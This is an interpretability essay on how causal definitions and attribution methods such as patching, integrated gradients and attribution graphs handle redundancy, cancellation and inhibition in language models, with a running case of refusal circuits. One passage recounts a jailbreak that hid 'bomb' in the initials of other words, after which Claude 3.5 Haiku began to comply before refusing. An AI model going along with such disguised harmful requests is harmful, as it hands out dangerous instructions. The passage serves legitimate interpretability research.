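An input can be a but-for cause and still receive no attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the path from the baseline. But setting x₂ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on in every possible order and averages the effects, gives each input ½. So does a later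 DeepLIFT rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective, which may be fair for dividing up credit, but leaving x₂ out of a list of causes is a mistake.

The shares also depend on the baseline. The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) already equals 1 at a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), so both inputs score 0. A researcher who used average activations as the baseline could get this result without noticing that the two inputs were redundant.

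Nor can the shares separate preemption from overdetermination. Recall the layer that reads head Q only when head Z is blank. Its output can be written as

Z + (1 − Z) × Q

where 1 means that a head carries "Mary" and 0 that it is blank. The formula multiplies out to Z + Q − ZQ, which treats the two heads identically, so each scores 0.5 when both carry the name.

This follows from Sundararajan and colleagues' deliberate requirement that any two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that the scores must ignore every aspect of how the network is implemented. The requirement is sensible for dividing credit among inputs, but whether the name came from Z or Q depends on the implementation. DeepLIFT doesn't meet this requirement, but its rules weren't designed to identify which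 head supplied the name.

### Cancelling effects

A gradient can also be small because steep effects cancel out. In the toy network with released opposition,

Y = P + B, with B = 1.2 − 0.8P

P has a direct slope of 1 and a slope of −0.8 through B, so its total gradient is 0.2. Neither route is saturated, and the slope is 0.2 everywhere, so averaging the gradient along a path wouldn't help.

When P is 3, attribution patching predicts that setting it to 0 will lower the margin by 0.6, and ablation gives the same result. If we block the gradient through B, only the direct slope of 1 remains, and the predicted fall is 3, which matches the result of ablating P with B frozen. Blocking the gradient through a component is thus the local counterpart of freezing it.

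Cancellation also makes gradient estimates sensitive to errors. In this example, ablating P has a direct effect of −3 and an indirect effect of +2.4. If a real network's curvature caused the indirect effect to be overestimated by 25%, the estimates would be −3 and +3, and P would appear to have no effect.

Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, one of the two corrections in their method AtP\*. GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, which is equivalent to fixing that layer's output at its clean value, and then averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. Suppose the toy network has ten layers, with P and B in different ones. Blocking P's own layer gives 0, blocking B's gives 3 and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.6. GradDrop divides the total by nine rather than ten, to make up for the 0 from P's own layer, and gets 0.87. This is higher than 0.6 but far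 below the frozen effect of 3. The ten separate results would be better for explaining one answer, since they show which layer hides P's contribution.

In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the rankings of the most important neurons that ordinary attribution patching had missed. Of the three that Kramár and colleagues highlight, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, a sign of strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect. Cancellation tended to depend on the pair of prompts, so GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many pairs. They recommend it mainly for single pairs, so it is more relevant to explaining one output than to describing a task.

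### Saturated and redundant attention

The other correction in AtP\* deals with attention. An attention head scores each position it can read by comparing that position's key vector with the current position's query vector. A softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two positions, and the first position's score is 7 higher. The first position's attention weight is then 0.9991, and the slope of the softmax at that point is only 0.0009. If patching the first position's key makes its score 7 lower than the other's, the weight falls by 0.998, but the gradient predicts a fall of 14 × 0.0009, or about 0.013. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched key or query and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. The recomputation takes less compute than two forward passes.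 When Pythia-12B was prompted for the country that Barcelona is in, this correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

A more accurate estimate of the effect of changing one key doesn't help when two positions carry the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) describes an attention head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores moves its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Removing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. The exact effect of changing one key is zero here, so a better estimate is still zero.

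The gradient for score j has a simple form. If sₖ is the weight on position k and gₖ is the rate at which the output rises with that weight, then

gradient = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

Positions with the same information have the same g, so their terms vanish, and the other positions have so little weight that they add almost nothing.

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which spreads the weights more evenly. For example, scores of 5, 5 and 0 give weights of 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, but at a temperature of 5 the weights become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The third position then has enough weight for the gradient to show that the first two matter. This approximates the effect of changing several scores at once. GIM also holds the normalisation factor fixed and corrects for double counting where the network multiplies two quantities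 that depend on the same activation.

### How closely the estimates match patching

Zhang and Wang compared estimates from several methods with the measured effects of single patches. The table gives each method's average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients, one head at a time | GIM |
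|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow | 71.4 |

The curvature columns show Zhang and Wang's correction, which adds a term for how the slope changes. They found that most of the error came from non-linear steps later in the network. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the neuron's own activation function had a correlation of only 0.04 with the curvature of the whole network's response. Correcting only the first non-linear step, as AtP\* does for attention, may therefore leave much of the error, but they didn't include AtP\* in the comparison.

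On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimated the effect of L4H11 by a factor of 4.4. This head, one of those that help detect the repeated name, ranked 7th by actual patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the curvature correction raised it to 12th. On facts, even the best method for each model left large errors, ranging from 32% in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 64% in Pythia-410M.

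Relevance patching (*RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a signal that treats attention weights, normalisation factors and part of each activation function as constants. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on the indirect-object task, its scores correlated with actual patching at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. Because the method holds attention weights constant, it misses any effect that works by changing where a head attends, which is how the S-inhibition heads influence the name movers.

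All these comparisons use single patches as the standard. A method that matched them perfectly would give x₁ and x₂ scores of 0 in the function min(1, x₁ + x₂). GIM's large errors are hard to interpret because a method that estimates joint effects should disagree with single patches where components are redundant. Edin and colleagues report that GIM did better than earlier methods on a benchmark that tests whole circuits. Zhang and Wang accept that GIM has a different aim.

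Tests of whole circuits give some evidence that reducing the effects of saturation helps. *EAP-GP* (2025) introduces a method designed to do this. On a task about countries and their capitals, with 99.2% of connections removed, circuits scored 44% with plain edge attribution, 75% with EAP-IG and 83% with the new method. With 96.8% removed, the scores were 87%, 92% and 94%. The three methods were much closer on the indirect-object task.

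The choice of method can also change the explanation of a single prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* scored the same examples with EAP-IG and relevance patching, and the two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped less than the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks.

The most direct test of a method on redundant components is whether it finds GPT-2 small's known backup heads. In the intact model, Gong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.581 for EAP-IG and 0.665 for GradDrop. The AUC rose to 0.938 when they compared GradDrop scores before and after removing the name movers.

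## Inhibition, double prevention and features that are absent

A component can matter to an answer because it keeps another component off. This is double prevention, in which one event prevents a second that would have prevented a third. In Hall's main example, Suzy flies a bomber to its target with Billy as her fighter escort. Hundreds of miles from her, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down, and the bombing goes ahead. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, yet nothing passes from the shot to Suzy, her plane or the target.

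The shot passes the but-for test, so it is a cause under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions. It is also a cause under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, despite that definition's production condition. The condition requires a path of variables that change, and "the enemy attacks" is such a variable, even though its actual value is "no". Production in Hall's sense requires a sequence of events that happened, and the enemy's attack didn't happen.

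### Hall's argument for two concepts

When Hall informally polled people about the shot, their judgments varied a lot, so he argues from general principles. If the shot caused the bombing, it acted at a distance, with no chain of events connecting them. Ordinary collisions would also act at a distance whenever one collision prevented a second that would have prevented a third. Some philosophers fill the gap with omissions, such as the enemy's failure to approach Suzy. Hall replies that these omissions would lie along the route the enemy would have flown, which needn't cross the route Suzy actually flew, because she might have swerved if he had come near.

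His second argument is more important for networks. Suppose the enemy was waiting for orders by radio. If his base would have told him to attack, the bombing depends on Billy's shot, but if it would have told him to go home, it doesn't. The shot, the crash and Suzy's flight could be exactly the same in both cases, so whether the shot was a cause would depend on orders that nobody sent.

Dependence is also not transitive here, as in the case of the boulder and the hiker. The bombing depends on the shot, and the shot depends on the alarm clock that woke the enemy in time to fly. But the bombing does not depend on the alarm, and nobody thinks the alarm helped cause it.

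Hall therefore counts the shot as a cause in the sense of dependence but not production. He admits production seems more central, but he still counts dependence as a kind of causation because it matters for explanations and decisions.

### Guns, muscles and falling pillars

Schaffer argues in *Causation by Disconnection* that causes often have no physical connection to their effects. In a cocked gun, a catch called the sear holds back a spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear, the spring uncoils, and the gun fires. This is double prevention, because the trigger only stops the sear from stopping the spring. If double prevention were never causation, pulling a trigger would never cause a gun to fire. Similarly, calcium makes a muscle contract by stopping a protein that was stopping the fibre from contracting.

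Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, accepts that pulling the trigger causes the gun to fire, and agrees with Hall that there is no production in cases like the bomber. Skow counts double prevention as causation only if it interrupts something that is already preventing the effect. The sear was already holding the spring back when the trigger moved it, but the enemy pilot never started preventing Suzy's bombing. Similarly, if two pillars lean on each other and someone pushes one away, the push causes the other to fall. Lactose also meets this condition when it causes *E. coli* to make the enzymes that digest it, because it disables a protein that was repressing the genes for them.

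This distinction classifies the standard examples well and answers Hall's arguments about distance and transitivity. It answers the first because something already holding a process back must be in contact with it, and the second because the alarm-clock case depends on a threat that never gets going. But the distinction requires one thing to restrain another for a period of time, which is hard to find in a single forward pass.

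Accepting absences as causes also raises the problem of where to stop. Hall notes that if dependence is enough for causation, the causes of his typing include the failure of a meteorite to hit his house and the President's failure to walk in and interrupt him.

### A network that declines by default

Suppose a chat model declines to answer unless it recognises the name in the question. Feature K is 1 if the name is known and 0 otherwise. Feature D promotes a reply such as "I can't answer", and K inhibits it:

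D = max(0, 3 − 4K)

Y = 2 − D

Y is the margin of an answer over a refusal, and the model answers if Y is above 0. When the name is known, K is 1, D is 0 and Y is 2.

Ablating K raises D to 3 and lowers Y to −1, so the answer depends on K. D's inactivity is also a but-for cause, because setting D to 3 also lowers Y to −1. But the rest of the network contributes the whole margin of 2, so a sum of active contributions to the margin includes nothing from K or D.

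K affects the margin only through D, so freezing D at 0 hides K's effect, unlike freezing a backup, which exposed the primary head's effect. K is still a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, because the definition does not require the analyst to freeze anything.

Now add a second inhibitor L, perhaps a feature for familiar topics, which is also 1:

D = max(0, 3 − 4K − 4L)

Ablating either inhibitor, K or L, alone leaves D at 0, but ablating both raises it to 3. K and L are therefore a joint cause of the answer, while D's being off is still a cause by itself. Someone who ablated the active features one at a time would miss both inhibitors, although switching on D alone would reverse the answer.

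If L came on only when K was off, this would be early preemption, and K would count as a cause with L frozen at 0. That verdict is less intuitive here than it is for Suzy's rock. In one of Hall's variants, a bomb under the enemy's seat would have gone off moments after Billy fired. One could reasonably say that the enemy was then no threat to Suzy and that Billy's shot didn't cause the bombing.

The default push towards refusal, the 3 in the formula, corresponds to the enemy's unsent orders. Without this push, K would still be 1 and D would still be 0, but the answer would no longer depend on K. So a researcher can't tell from the activations on this prompt alone whether K mattered.

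On Skow's view, K probably isn't a cause of the answer, because D never starts to hold the answer back. Skow also discusses James Woodward's proposal that people accept double prevention as causation when the dependence would survive many changes in circumstances. This would support counting K as a cause if the default refusal is present on nearly every chat prompt. Skow rejects the proposal because pushing one pillar still seems to cause the other to fall even when a slight change in room temperature would have brought in a backup pusher. Whether or not K counts as a cause, an explanation of why the model answered instead of declining needs to include K.

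### Known and unknown names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a circuit much like this one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology. Features that respond to chat prompts in general activated this group, as did features for unfamiliar names. Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", so the default of declining to answer seems to belong to its role as an assistant.

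The model answered "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. The "can't answer" features were off or weaker than on the Batkin prompt, and features for known names and known answers inhibited them. Boosting these inhibiting features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model produce words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

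Other results fitted less well. Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make the model decline, possibly because the inhibiting features were still active. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their original activations to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The circuit helps to explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image classification that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined. Several of the features for known names and answers were weakly active on the Karpathy prompt. When the researchers suppressed them strongly, the "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually the model declined. Recognising Karpathy's name had apparently inhibited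 the "can't answer" features, although the model didn't know the answer. This explains why the model answered, but not why it named that paper. It presumably did so because of what it associates with Karpathy, who is known for work on deep learning.

### Tests on other models

Later work makes it doubtful that strong interventions show what a model normally does. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined two published features in Gemma 2 2B, one for known names and one for unknown names. When they strongly boosted the unknown-name feature, the model declined 79% of questions about unknown names, up from 33%. Setting the feature near the top of its natural range raised that rate by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

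They then swapped feature values between 148 matched pairs of questions. The model declined 27.7 percentage points more often when the name was unknown. The table shows how much of that gap each swap accounted for.

| Feature | Value from the unknown-name question put into the known-name one | Value from the known-name question put into the unknown-name one |
|---|---|---|
| Known name | 5% | 20% |
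| Unknown name | 12% | 7% |

None of the four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. The first entry, which is the closest test of K, suggests that this single feature does little to prevent refusals in Gemma.

Redundancy is another possible explanation, as with inhibitors K and L. In Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li tested the direction defined by the average difference between activations on known and unknown names. Copying its value from unknown-name questions into known-name ones reproduced 89% of the gap, but the reverse swap removed only 7%. They suggest that later components may compensate for the reverse swap, which would make this direction look less important than it is. Their results don't refute the account of Haiku, because Che and Li edited single features or directions at one token of smaller models, while the Anthropic researchers edited groups of features.

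Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a different order in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Early components built up a preference for answering, and later ones opposed it, often too weakly. On average, the models preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions. Amplifying the later components even 1,000-fold hardly reduced that error, whereas amplifying the early ones tenfold nearly eliminated refusals of answerable questions. In these models, refusal looks more like a late correction than a default. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether familiar names suppress the later components, so the kind of inhibition found in Haiku could still occur.

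A signal that identifies an unknown name may not cause a refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction that perfectly separated fake names from real ones but lowered the scores of refusal words.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a related difficulty with false answers whose internal states are specific to their subject, which may be true of the Karpathy answer. A model trained on 1,000 refusals to questions that draw such answers still declined only 33% of new questions of this kind.

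### Heads that keep attention off a name

The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small also work by prevention, because they block attention to "John" that would have raised John's logit and could have stopped "Mary" from being the top prediction.

Attention weights must add up to 1, so this isn't pure double prevention. Suppose a name mover adds 4 times its attention weight on each name to that name's logit. If it splits its attention equally between "Mary" and "John", the margin is 0. If the S-inhibition heads change the split to 0.8 for "Mary" and 0.2 for "John", the margin is 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4. Half of this gain comes from copying "John" less and half from copying "Mary" more. The second half is harder to classify, because the name mover copies "Mary" more only because "John" takes up less of its attention.

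### What attribution graphs leave out

The Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs, which trace how the features active on one prompt contribute to a chosen token. A feature's contribution to another is its activation multiplied by a weight, so an inactive feature contributes nothing and the graph omits it. On the Jordan prompt, a standard graph would leave out any "can't answer" feature that was fully off, along with the inhibition that kept it off. The researchers could study these features on the Jordan prompt because they had already found them on the Batkin prompt.

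Other methods differ in what they detect. The table applies four of them to the network with one inhibitor, with an unknown-name prompt as the corrupted prompt. The entries below the first row are measured or predicted changes in the margin.

| Method | K | D |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution to the margin | 0 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | −3 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | −3 |
| Activation patching | −3 | −3 |

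Zero ablation can't detect D because D is already 0. Attribution patching misses K because K inhibits D more strongly than is needed to keep D at 0, so a slight fall in K doesn't change D. Averaging the gradient as K rises from 0 to 1 would recover K's full effect. Activation patching finds both D and K, but only if the other prompt switches D on.

Injecting activation into inactive features one at a time would also find D, but a model can have tens of millions of features to test. It would also find the equivalent of Hall's meteorites, features that could have changed the answer, though there was no reason to expect them to be active. The Anthropic researchers suggest looking for features that are one ablation away from being active. Ablating K and rerunning the network would reveal every feature that K alone was suppressing. This gives a reasonable rule for which absences to count, though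 it misses D when D has two inhibitors.

An attribution graph can also miss features that nothing suppressed. In another experiment, a prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word and began to comply before refusing in the next sentence. The graph couldn't explain why Haiku hadn't refused at once, because the relevant features were weak or inactive. When the researchers activated a feature representing bomb-making at ten times the level it reached later in the reply, the model could refuse immediately. The refusal may therefore have come late because a feature was absent, even though no other feature was inhibiting it.

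Attribution graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so like relevance patching, they miss heads that work by redirecting attention, such as the S-inhibition heads. Fixing attention also reversed a result on the bomb prompt, where features that mark a new sentence seemed to help trigger Haiku's late refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features with attention fixed, the model refused more directly, but when attention could respond, it kept complying. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to these graphs. That should make causes like the S-inhibition heads easier to see, but finding suppressed features like D is a separate problem.

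## How many causes the definitions return in a large network

A list of causes would be useless if it included every inactive feature that could have changed an answer. Critics of the Halpern–Pearl definitions object more broadly that almost everything in a network becomes a cause if an analyst can change one component and adjust others until the output depends on the first.

The list of causes is long because of how far the analyst may change the candidate cause, what values the other components may take, and how many sets of components pass the test. Restricting one can leave the other two unchanged.

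### Large changes to one component

The but-for test requires only that *some* alternative value of a component would have changed the outcome. Suppose an attention head in GPT-2 small could write a vector v that raises the margin of "Mary" over "John". It could also write −v, which lowers the margin, and a large enough multiple of −v would put "John" ahead. The final rescaling doesn't prevent this, because it shrinks everything in the residual stream by the same factor.

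If an intervention can set an attention head's output to any value, nearly every head, including those that contributed nothing, is a but-for cause of nearly every answer. Every but-for cause is also a cause under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions, so none of them excludes any of these heads.

Omissions lengthen the list of causes further. In an example Halpern discusses, Billy stays ill because his assigned doctor forgets to give him his medicine. Any of the hospital's 99 other doctors could also have treated him. If the causal model has a variable for each doctor, all 100 failures to treat Billy pass the but-for test. Most inactive features in a network are like the other 99 doctors.

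### Free choice of witness values

The original and updated definitions also let the analyst set other components to values they didn't actually have. A very small contribution can then count as a cause, even if the only change the analyst may make to it is to remove it.

Suppose the margin is 3 and one head contributes 0.01 of it. The last MLP comes after every head, so changing it affects no head. If the MLP can take any value, we can choose one that lowers the margin to 0.005 and hold everything else at its actual value. The answer is still "Mary" with the head in place, but removing the head lowers the margin to −0.005 and the answer becomes "John". The head is a cause under both definitions, and so is every other head that adds to the margin.

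Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on options that nobody took, as in Dyrkolbotn's poisoning example. In one of Halpern's cases, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. If A's only alternative was to dump nothing, B is not a cause under these two definitions. If A could have dumped 50, B is a cause, because with 50 from A the fish would have died only if B polluted too. Under the modified definition, only A is a cause in both cases. Halpern is unsure which answer is right, since the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause.

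### The number of joint causes

The modified definition holds witnesses at their actual values, but it can still return a huge number of joint causes. It returned 126 in the nine-head election. As an extreme example, suppose that all 144 heads in GPT-2 small contributed equally, and that removing any 11 heads would leave the answer unchanged but removing any 12 would change it. There would then be about 10¹⁷ joint causes, which would take more than three years to list at a billion per second.

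Real heads contribute unequally and respond to one another, so the true number of joint causes could be very different. For 144 heads, it can be at most about 1.5 × 10⁴², because no joint cause can contain another.

The modified definition also keeps some dubious causes as parts of joint causes. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The original and updated definitions count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, because the victim would have needed it if the coffee had been poisoned. Under the modified definition, the antidote isn't a cause by itself, but it is part of a joint cause with the absence of poison. In a network, a feature is in the same position as the antidote if it would have suppressed another feature, had that feature been active.

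An analyst could list only the small joint causes, but this can leave out many causes. In the experiments on random models in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, only 59.4% of the causes had eight variables or fewer.

### Restricting values and witnesses

Taking alternative values only from real prompts rules out artificially large vectors, but it makes the list of but-for causes depend on how many prompts the researcher collects. A head qualifies if even one alternative value changes the answer, so each new prompt can only add heads to the list. With enough prompts, most heads might qualify. A researcher can prevent this by fixing a small set of prompts in advance or by requiring a certain share of the alternatives to change the answer, but the list then depends on the prompts or the share chosen.

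Limiting witnesses to their actual values removes the head that contributed 0.01 logits from the causes, because the margin without it is still 2.99. The restriction can also exclude plausible causes. In a case Halpern takes from Clark Glymour and colleagues, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay by the campfire. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the first person disagrees with all four others, that person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so everyone goes.

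The original and updated definitions count all five votes as causes of the decision to go, including the three against it. Under the modified definition, only the first person's vote is a cause by itself. Switching the second person's vote would not have changed the outcome, because the first person wins even when alone against the other four. Halpern thinks the first two votes both caused the outcome, and he gets this result by adding variables that record which rule decided the vote. Without those variables, the second vote is only part of a joint cause with one of the three opposing votes. To do the same for a network, a researcher would need to find activations that show which route produced the answer.

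Another option is to limit how many components the analyst may freeze. When L9H9, a name mover in GPT-2 small, is removed, only the 24 heads in the two later layers can respond, so freezing any other head makes no difference. If the MLPs always respond freely, there are about 16.8 million possible witnesses, but only 2,325 of them contain three heads or fewer. A limit of three would miss L9H9 if it had four backups and any one of them could preserve the answer. The limit therefore excludes the components with the most backups, which single ablations are already likely to miss.

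Lee and Bareinboim's minimality requirement also shortens the list, because a candidate can't get credit for a change that its witness could make alone.

### Ranking situations by how normal they are

Halpern applies his normality ranking to the 100 doctors by giving each situation a number, which is higher for less normal situations:

| Situation | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him | 0 |
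| One doctor is assigned and treats him | 1 |
| One doctor is assigned and nobody treats him | 2 |
| One doctor is assigned and a different one treats him | 3 |

The actual situation has rank 2, and a witness can't have a higher rank. Treatment by the assigned doctor has rank 1 and treatment by any of the other 99 doctors has rank 3, so only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause.

Halpern considered allowing only situations strictly more normal than the actual one. But under that rule, if A beats B by 6 votes to 5 and all voting patterns are equally normal, no vote for A is a cause of A's victory.

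In a network, a researcher could rank situations by how often features are active on real prompts. This would remove most absences from the list of causes, but it could also remove absences that matter. A feature for bomb-making is rarely active, so its absence would usually count as normal, yet that absence may explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku began to comply with the hidden request for bomb-making instructions. The ranking would need to reflect what is normal for prompts of that kind, just as Halpern's ranking reflects what is normal for a doctor assigned to a patient. The researcher would then have to decide which prompts are of the same kind.

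Normality also fails to exclude some doubtful causes. Halpern describes an objection by Schumacher in which an engineer switches a train from the left track to the right, but both tracks are blocked, so the train can't arrive. Under the original and updated definitions, switching the train is a cause of its failure to arrive, because it would have arrived if the left track had been clear and the engineer had not switched it. A clear track is more normal than a blocked one, so the ranking allows this witness. The modified definition excludes the witness because the left track was actually blocked.

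Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock later developed a version in which some situations are neither more nor less normal than others. They also use normality to grade causes, as *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* notes, but this ranks the causes without assigning them numbers. Degrees of responsibility are numerical, but all nine heads in the election get the same number.

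### Using fewer, coarser variables

A researcher can shorten the list of causes by treating each layer as one variable, which gives 12 variables instead of 144 heads. Each layer can be part of the candidate cause, frozen, or free to respond, so there are only about 530,000 combinations, and searching all of them would be easy.

In GPT-2 small, layer 10 contains a name mover, several backups and L10H7, which lowers the right answer's score. A result for the whole layer would not show which of these heads mattered. Leaving variables out of the causal model also loses information. If the model omits the 99 other doctors, the definition no longer returns them as causes, but it also can't identify one of them who should have treated Billy.

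### Averaging over many tests

*A Computationally Feasible Framework*, published in September 2026, proposes averaging over many witnesses instead of searching for one that works. Its method, probabilistic causal impact, scores a candidate X by repeating these steps:

1. Draw values for all the sources of chance in the model.
2. Draw a set of variables to change, including X, and a set of witnesses to hold at their actual values.
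3. Draw alternative values for the variables to be changed.
4. Run the model twice with the same chance values, once with those variables at their actual values and once with them at the alternatives.
5. Score the result, for example by recording 1 if the actual outcome occurs in the first run but not in the second.

The final score is the average multiplied by the probability of drawing a set that contains X. The analyst chooses the distributions of sets and alternative values.

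In the main example, a bank checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men who apply for a loan, and rejects anyone it doesn't check. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit, without checking her credit. The table compares the method with Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency, which here measures how likely changing one feature alone is to reverse the decision.

| Method | Alice's gender | Alice's credit |
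|---|---|---|
| Pearl's measure | 0.045 | 0.180 |
| Probabilistic causal impact, no witnesses | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| Same, with "failed a credit check" as a possible witness | 0.263 | 0.199 |

Only the version with a witness gives the intuitive ranking, with gender first. Credit still scores about three-quarters as high as gender. In the paper, a preempted cause is meant to keep some share, because the bank might have checked Alice's credit.

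But that possibility doesn't explain most of the score. If we count only cases where the bank doesn't check Alice, changing her credit alone never gets her the loan. Credit still scores about two-thirds as much as gender, because the method sometimes changes both together. An idle backup head could get a positive score in the same way. The analyst could avoid this by changing one variable at a time, but then two active heads that were each enough to produce the answer would both score zero.

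Averaging doesn't necessarily shorten the list either. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a candidate has a positive score exactly when it is an actual cause under the modified definition. The analyst would then have the same causes, each with a score, and would still need a cutoff. Sampling can also miss causes. If only one of L9H9's 16.8 million witnesses showed that it was a cause, uniform sampling would typically take millions of draws to find that witness.

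The researchers first tested the method on an artificial model with additive, redundant and preempted causes. It passed ten of twelve checks. Their main results include only those ten, and they report the two failures separately as diagnostics. In one of the failed checks, a variable's score should have risen when the variable was no longer preempted, but the measured rise was too small to distinguish from noise.

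A second test used many copies of the story of Suzy and Billy, where the outcome was that every bottle breaks. With a 60-minute limit, exact search failed at about 17 variables, while sampling reached roughly 73 to 145. Sampling identified the right thrower more than 85% of the time in models with up to 60 or 89 variables (the paper gives both figures). It only had to choose between two known candidates for each bottle, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

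The researchers also applied the method to a simulated epidemic and to a commercial model for valuing property. In the epidemic, it gave lockdown about twice as much responsibility as masks. Nobody knows the right attribution for the property model, so that test shows only that the method can run at that scale.

### How hard the search is

Checking that a witness works takes one run of the model, but ruling out a cause requires showing that every possible witness fails. Problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check belong to the class NP. The hardest of them are called NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves them all in polynomial time. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a candidate is a cause.

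| Definition | Complexity | What the analyst must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Modified, one component | NP-complete | Some witness works |
| Modified, a set | D₁ᴾ-complete | Some witness works, and none works for a smaller set |
| Original | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Some witness works and also passes every test in part (b) |
| Updated | D₂ᴾ-complete | The same with a stricter part (b), and no smaller set qualifies |

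Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems that would be in NP if we could solve other NP problems instantly. Problems in the D classes involve both finding something and ruling something out. Causes under the original definition are always single variables, so there is no need to check smaller sets separately.

Halpern proved the results for the modified definition. His proof for one component starts with any logical formula and builds a model in which a variable X and several copies of it are all 0. The output is 1 if X is 1 and the copies' values make the formula true. Changing X to 1 changes every copy to 1 except those the analyst freezes at 0. Choosing which copies to freeze, called the witness, therefore determines which variables in the formula are true, and X is a cause of the output being 0 exactly when some choice makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-complete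 problem.

ReLU neurons can compute the same functions, so the result also applies to neural networks. It is a worst-case result, so a particular head may be much easier to test.

Finding the smallest circuit that is enough for an answer is also NP-hard in general. Suppose an answer needs several signals and each head supplies some of them. The smallest sufficient circuit is then the smallest set of heads that together supply all the signals, and finding that set is the set-cover problem.

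CausEx, the exact search over a classifier's inputs, can handle more than 28 variables if it searches only for small causes. When its developers limited it to causes with at most eight variables, it finished almost every run on up to 38 variables and some on 56. In the worst case, the full search examines nearly 2 × 3ⁿ groups of possibilities for n variables, or about 10⁶⁹ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

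Neither this search nor Lee and Bareinboim's tests of their own algorithm covered the heads, neurons or features of a language model. Gong and colleagues' freezing experiments on GPT-2 small did test heads, but only selected sets of them. Such a test can show that a head is a cause, but a head that fails it may still be one.

It may still be possible to determine exactly whether a single late head is a cause. Trying all 16.8 million witnesses for L9H9 on one prompt should be practical in such a small model, but the induction head L5H5 has about 5 × 10²¹ witnesses because there are 72 heads in later layers.

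### Whether a long list is a mistake

Defenders can reply that events do have many causes, and that choosing which to mention is a separate, practical step. Lewis took this view in 1973, when he declined to analyse how people single out one cause as "the" cause. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire, which needs oxygen, though we would normally mention oxygen only when explaining something like a fire on Mount Everest.

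This is a good answer to the complaint about the number of joint causes. Each of the 126 sets in the nine-head election corresponds to a true fact about the network, and "any five of the nine heads" describes them all. A real network may not be regular enough for such a short description.

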